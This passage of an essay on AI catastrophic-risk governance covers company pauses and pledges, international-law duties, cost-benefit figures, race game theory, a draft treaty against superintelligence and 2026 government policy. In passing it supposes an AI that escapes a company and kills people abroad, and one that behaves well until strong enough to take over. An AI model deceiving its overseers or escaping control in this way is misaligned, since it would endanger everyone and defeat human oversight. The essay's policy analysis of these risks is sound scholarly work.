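The law could not easily protect everything Coxon did. If employees could legally publish whatever they considered dangerous, they could expose model designs that thieves and rival governments would want. But a law could let any employee, not only safety staff, take confidential evidence of a catastrophic danger to a regulator. Engineers who train a model may notice a problem before the safety team does.

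### Pledges and pauses

The most demanding duty is to stop. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to halt training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. According to The Next Web, the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin describes the new version as giving up the promise to slow or stop if the company cannot provide enough assurance about the risks.

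The race argument explains why a company might do this in good conscience. In the example above, a careful company that halts alone lets the careless one win, which raises the risk from 10% to 12%. If Anthropic is in that position, keeping the pledge could lead to 160 million more deaths in expectation, and few people think anyone should keep a promise that does that much harm.

Yet people relied on the pledge. Some may have joined the company or trusted it because of the pledge, and legislators may have seen less need for a binding rule. A pledge to stop when the danger becomes too great is only worth having if the company keeps it when stopping is expensive. Before the change, Carlsmith had argued that the way companies revise such policies shows the limits of relying on them. Anthropic could reasonably have said from the start that it would halt only if its main competitors did too. That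 promise would have been weaker but easier to keep, and would have given competitors a reason to make the same promise.

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has defended Anthropic's wider record by citing, among other things, its support for SB 53, its delay in releasing a model called Mythos, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps came at substantial cost. They are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, although none of them required it to leave the race.

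OpenAI did halt some work after the Hugging Face attack. Nolan reports that both it and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes a narrower pause, in some evaluations, while the companies added monitoring and other safeguards. In either case, OpenAI's halt was brief. It disclosed the attack in late July and on 28 August began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public release.

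The halt at least shows that a frontier company can stop some of its work without collapsing. It was a reasonable response to a fault in the testing procedures, which engineers can find and repair in a few weeks, but it was far too short to address the problem Hubinger described, since nobody expects to learn how to align a superintelligence in a month. A company that pauses should therefore say in advance what it needs to learn before it resumes. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because it had solved the problem or because it no longer wanted to wait.

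A longer pause would also depend on who controls the company. A commenter on Carlsmith's post wondered whether investors would replace Amodei if he gave up the race. The commenter believed that, as of November 2024, a trust set up to protect Anthropic's mission controlled three of the five board seats, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this. An executive who expects to face this choice should secure the power to stop before selling shares to thousands of new owners.

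On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of models". He then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But paddo points out that Amodei explicitly does not ask companies in the essay to halt training, whereas Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. Paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement changed nothing. That seems too harsh. A company that believes a sudden halt would give the lead to someone worse can favour slowing down together without contradicting itself, and Amodei has now publicly committed himself to a position that others can hold him to.

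Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories, and that he and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's essay. If they mean it, the most common excuse for racing is now much weaker among the leading American companies, because each has heard the others say they would rather go slower.

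They still give two reasons for not agreeing to stop. The first is that Chinese companies have produced competitive models and have made no such offer. The second is that a pact between American competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law, and two people with knowledge of the matter told Isaac and Conger that the companies fear this. Because of the legal worry, a company that believes it is taking a 10% risk with everyone's life has a duty to ask the government for permission to make such a pact.

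## What states owe their own people and one another

Companies can ask for permission to slow down together, but only governments can grant it, and only governments can make an unwilling company stop. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges them to act. Their argument has three steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies to AI as well as to the environment.
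2. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
3. Combined with precaution, this duty extends to grave threats that nobody has proved, so states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

If they are right, governments are already breaking the law. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, requires its members to consider banning uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights or democracy, but it does not specifically address extinction.

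### Whether precaution is a rule for AI

The most influential version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It covers only cost-effective measures "to prevent environmental degradation". Druzin and colleagues point out that later treaties on chemicals and biotechnology also adopt the principle, and that a European Union court treats it as a general principle of EU law. They add that the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, so precaution was always meant to protect people.

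The last point proves little, since a building code also protects people but does not apply to medicines. Several authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite in their footnotes also disagree with them. Appeal judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) said in 1998 that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. A WTO panel added in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general or customary rule. The law is moving in their direction. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described a trend towards customary status in 2011, and in 2024 it told states to apply precaution to greenhouse gases. But both opinions concerned the environment, so a court that applied the principle to AI would be extending the law.

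Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires states to act or merely allows them to. Even the weaker reading would help a government that restricted an AI product and faced a complaint from a trading partner. It could cite a WTO ruling on asbestos, in which the judges accepted that a state may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. On the stronger reading, states must act once there are plausible signs of danger, as the law of the sea tribunal held in 2011 about companies that mine the seabed.

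Under the strongest reading, developers would have to prove that their systems are safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI because developers hold most of the information about the danger, but they concede that this reading lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe therefore goes far beyond what the law clearly requires.

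### The right to life as a duty to protect

The second step has much better legal support. The main human rights treaties protect the right to life, and Druzin and colleagues consider that right part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The duty not to kill arbitrarily has little effect on the private companies that build the leading AI models, because human rights law binds states. But a state must also protect people from dangerous activities on its territory, whoever runs them.

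In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. In this line of cases, the court requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Training a frontier model might be such an activity, although experts disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, whereas engineers know how methane explodes.

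Human rights bodies differ on how certain a threat must be before a state has a duty to act. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. A complaint about superintelligence would probably fail that test. Druzin and colleagues prefer the standard that the UN Human Rights Committee adopted in 2019, which covers "reasonably foreseeable threats". They note that the committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away when Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas.

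That case supports their argument less than they suggest. The committee's majority found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home, family and culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that there was still time to protect people from a superintelligence ten years away. The reply would be that a sea wall built in the ninth year still works, while safety research may take decades and has to succeed before the first dangerous system exists.

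The danger also crosses borders, since an AI that escaped from a company in California could kill people in Kenya. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that states can be responsible for serious environmental damage abroad if it comes from activities on their territory. Druzin and colleagues extend this to AI, which seems reasonable, as a foreigner's death is no less serious than a citizen's. But this responsibility would be hard to enforce, because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and no international human rights court has jurisdiction over either country. The United States never ratified the treaty that the Inter-American Court applies. It ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, but has long denied that the treaty applies abroad. China signed the UN treaty but has not ratified it.

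Even a court that accepted the whole argument would probably not order a ban, because states have considerable freedom in how they protect life. For a state with frontier companies on its territory, the best-supported duty is the more modest one of finding out how dangerous their work is and telling the public. This follows the reasoning of a 2009 case in which the European Court ruled against Romania because it had failed to assess the risks of an industrial site properly and to inform the people living nearby.

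### A case that needs no future generations

Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on saving lives. When they consider building a road barrier, for example, they estimate how many deaths it will prevent and put a value on each. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter.

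Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument has implications that voters in a democracy would not accept. It implies that if the loss of future people is overwhelmingly bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from everyone alive today to reduce the risk of extinction very slightly. Shulman and Thornley would still let longtermists persuade people to pay for additional measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, and they think governments should fund these when the public is willing to pay.

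Shulman and Thornley start with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley count only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people out of a population below 9 billion, so each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

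Suppose a programme reduced this risk by 0.1 percentage points in a country of 340 million people. It would save 340,000 lives in expectation (0.001 × 340 million). If the government values each life at $10 million, the programme is worth up to $3.4 trillion.

This sum depends on Ord's estimates, in which AI accounts for a little over half of the total risk. The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is only about 0.05% per decade, so no programme aimed at AI could lower the risk over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. But removing a tenth of that risk would save an expected 17,000 American lives, worth $170 billion. So a sceptic who accepts the superforecasters' figure should still support substantial spending on safety, if it reduces the risk.

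The same method gives much less support to a halt. In an economy of $30 trillion a year, a halt that reduced output by 1% for ten years would cost $3 trillion, nearly the whole value of the programme above. Any deaths caused by delays to new medicines would add to the harm. A government that relied on cost-benefit analysis alone would try inspections and research first, and stop development only if it thought the risk was high and a halt would remove much of it.

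Putting a price on human survival is also awkward. In a book on catastrophe, the American judge Richard Posner valued extinction at $600 trillion when he assessed whether a particle accelerator near New York was worth the tiny risk of destroying the Earth. He valued each of 6 billion lives at $50,000, based on what people pay to avoid small risks, then doubled the total to allow for future generations. He calculated that the accelerator would produce a net loss of $100 million. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on whether a court could stop such an experiment, calls the analysis fragile. At the $10 million per life used above, Posner's figure for extinction would be 200 times as high.

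*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats the ruin of humanity as an infinite harm, because it lasts forever, and concludes that no finite benefit could justify any chance of it. This captures why extinction seems different from a bad recession, but it gives a government no way to choose between imperfect policies. A treaty that cut the risk from 10% to 1% and one that cut it to 9.9% would both leave an infinite expected loss. A large but finite estimate of the harm is more useful, even if it is rough.

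Another flaw of national cost-benefit analysis is that it leaves out foreigners. A country of 5 million that made the same calculation would find the 0.1-point reduction worth only $50 billion, and might prefer to let the United States pay for it. If every government reasons this way, the world will spend too little on safety, so states have a reason to share the cost.

### Whether a rival's conduct excuses a state

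States' usual excuse for not holding back on AI is that another country would overtake them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that President Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They identify three dangers in trying to win. The country that starts the race may lose it. Each side may fear that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a crisis could then turn into war, especially if they have handed decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Both sides may lose control of the technology. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint might provoke it to race.

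Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when a state would do better to pause, judged purely by self-interest. In their model, two states can each race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to come first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and ruins both. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states in a contest where the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology:

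| Choice | Chance that the state wins safely | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| It races, rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| It pauses, rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 12.3 points. Pausing is then better if the catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe win by 24.3 points and the risk of catastrophe by only 2.7 points, so pausing is better only if the catastrophe is more than about nine times as bad as winning is good. Between those two values, each state should do whatever it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

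Nine times is a low figure for extinction. Someone who accepted it would just about take a 10% risk of everyone dying for a 90% chance that their country wins the race, rather than safely losing it. Most people would surely refuse. Political leaders may see it differently, because they would share in the victory and face an election within a few years. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they model each country as a single rational actor and leave out such domestic politics.

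States behave differently when one is ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both take equal care, and both consider catastrophe two or three times as bad as winning is good, the leader should pause and the laggard should race. The leader gains little from haste, but the laggard has no other realistic chance of winning. A leading country that wants a pause therefore has to give the laggard a reason to accept one, perhaps a guaranteed share of the benefits. If the loser gets 30% of the prize, the thresholds for equal rivals fall from about 1.6 and 9 to 0.8 and 6.

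The model makes a moratorium look more attractive by assuming that a "pause" ends with one of the two states safely building superintelligence, which gives both a chance at supremacy. If a real ban lasted for decades, neither would gain supremacy, and the model's result would hold only if states valued the present balance of power about as highly as an even chance of supremacy.

Self-interest doesn't settle what a state owes to others. A government has a duty to keep its people from living under a hostile power, and stopping AI development alone makes that duty harder to fulfil while a rival races ahead. But people in Brazil or Indonesia gain little if the United States wins the race instead of China, and they bear the same risk of extinction from either. Human rights duties also don't depend on reciprocity, so a state must keep protecting lives even if its neighbour has stopped. A rival's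 conduct may therefore excuse a state from halting alone, but not from offering to halt together or from requiring safety measures that would barely slow its companies down.

### A treaty against premature superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for halting together comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers extinction the likely result of the present course. Scher and colleagues, who work there, think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their draft treaty therefore starts with a coalition led by both countries, which would press everyone else to join. Its main rules are:

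- **Training:** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, somewhat less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Training runs above 10²² operations need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips:** Owners must keep any cluster of AI chips worth more than about $500,000 in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police search for chips that nobody has declared.
- **Research:** States prohibit research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the treaty. Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars may continue.
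- **Enforcement:** The coalition uses sanctions against a country that tries to build superintelligence, and can escalate to disrupting the project.

The ban on research is the least familiar part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They include it because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After ten years at that pace, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need about 59,000 times fewer, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. Anyone who finds that surveillance intolerable has to accept either limits on research or a treaty that soon stops working.

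Verification is easier while training needs thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers. Checking what researchers are thinking about would be harder, although Scher and colleagues believe that at most tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They propose using interviews, whistleblowers and espionage. A secret project could still succeed, and they admit that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the treaty.

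They also acknowledge that people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades, and that the United States would give up its lead. A halt of that length would be very hard to justify on Bostrom's person-affecting view, but it would be a small loss to someone who cares mainly about future generations.

Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and inspect data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That may be true, but it compares the treaty only with an unregulated race. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with three alternatives and give their own rating of each risk:

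| Policy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Even supporters of a halt think it carries as much risk of lasting tyranny as light regulation does. The draft treaty increases that risk by giving control to an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Those two governments could then decide which computers a country in Africa may own, and threaten it if it disobeyed, even though it had never agreed to the rules. Part of the case for stopping anyone from gambling with everyone's life is that those at risk should have a say. A fair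 treaty would therefore need to give other states real votes, even if this made it slower to amend.

Barnett and Scher propose something more modest that people who oppose a halt could also accept. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, chip tracking and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development if they ever decide to. Like a fire brigade, the switch is worth having before anyone knows whether it will be needed. The tracking would still create some opportunity for abuse, but governments would not have to give up any beneficial AI until they used the switch.

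### Using accidents and unemployment to win a ban

No government is close to signing such a treaty, which raises the question of what advocates may do to change that. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggested that a ban might become possible after an AI accident frightened the public. They noted that safety work that prevents small accidents might therefore make a ban less likely, and so increase the risk of a fatal accident.

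Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never happen or might turn out to be unnecessary. They also doubt that such harm would lead to a ban. Companies could describe a small accident as a fault they had fixed, a very large accident might come too late, and a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to take over.

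They propose using unemployment instead. If AI rapidly replaced workers around the world, angry unions could demand a ban that safety researchers would never win by themselves. Slow job losses would not have this effect, because people would blame themselves and governments could buy them off. In the short run, they write, this might mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that cushion its effects, such as a universal basic income, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion."

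Sterri and Skjelbred want workers to lose their jobs so that governments will ban the technology. They concede that this is "ethically dubious", but consider it better than exploiting accidents. Society generally lets firms replace workers with machines because automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run. That defence doesn't fit their plan, because a successful ban would prevent many of those long-run benefits. The plan also needs one group to speed up automation while another befriends the people it has put out of work. As Sterri and Skjelbred recognise, the plan might collapse if the public found out, so workers could hardly be told enough to consent to it.

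In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they support causing accidents or standing by when one could and should help. They want people to be ready to use an accident to change policy once it has happened. Much safety law comes about this way, and nobody thinks it wrong to demand better fire exits after a fatal fire. People who cited the break-in at Hugging Face in calling for slower development did nothing worse. A harder case is a researcher who leaves accident prevention to campaign. This may make accidents slightly more likely, but so may leaving for any other career, and it differs from hiding a known fault in the hope that it will cause an outcry.

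Cappelen and colleagues also question whether unrest would produce a lasting ban. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in nineteenth-century England but failed to stop its use. The best counterexample they offer is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unemployed Americans have little influence over China, and a country that refused to join a ban could expect to grow faster than those that joined. Rapid automation could also make a ban harder to impose, because an economy that depends on AI can't easily give it up.

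Advocates who honestly think that AI will cause mass unemployment may say so, work with unions and support help for the people affected. But it is wrong to make those people's situation worse, or to block that help, in order to keep them angry.

### What governments were doing in late 2026

In 2026 the US government came closer to supervising AI companies than its official language suggests. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and included a statement that this was not a licence. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concludes that licensing now exists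 in practice.

The right to life may require licensing, but the American version lacks the openness that the European Court expected of Romania. The Information reported in November that officials would not disclose how the system works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). If the public can't see the tests or the standards, it can't judge whether the government withdrew a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

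The US government has been stricter with China than with its own companies. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule may slow Chinese development and give American companies more time to work on safety. But it does not require them to use the time that way, and China has less reason to trust an offer of joint restraint from a country that is restricting only its competitor.

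The European Union has amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay chiefly affects people whom AI already harms. The same amendment bans, from December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of real people. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even a complete European ban on AI development would do little to prevent catastrophe while the United States and China carried on. Europe's duty towards the rest of the world may therefore lie more in diplomacy than in restraining its own companies.

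China's official warnings about AI have grown stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, the country's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Such statements are easy to make, but the essay weakens the claim that Beijing would never discuss restraint. The United States could test China's sincerity by proposing mutual inspections.

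The most prominent proposal for American law came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

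Mandatory testing and a power to block training would meet much of the duty to supervise that Druzin and colleagues describe. The three-month waiting period is a much weaker measure. It may be long enough to find a fault in a particular model, but Scher and colleagues expect solving the underlying problem to take decades, and Anthropic's head of alignment research says the company does not yet have a plan for solving it.

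Critics attacked Amodei from both sides. David Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Safety advocates had already objected in October to a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that under the bill the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That standard is close to the "real and immediate risk" test from the 1998 European case, which precaution is supposed to replace. By the time anyone could prove that a loss of control was imminent, an order to stop might be useless. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different provision, which would have overridden some state laws. The power to block risky training in the November plan would be an improvement if it did not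 require the same proof.

None of these measures created an international body that could inspect a frontier company or order it to stop. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting human beings in the age of AI. On 30 October 2026, he told a group of AI scientists that many of the right ethical principles are already known. Catholic World News reports in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* that he called for institutions, especially international ones, to put those principles into practice, and for human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He is too optimistic about the principles, since people still disagree about how much risk is acceptable and whether to count future generations. But states can create a common inspectorate before settling those disputes, because they would need one to enforce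 almost any limit they agreed on.
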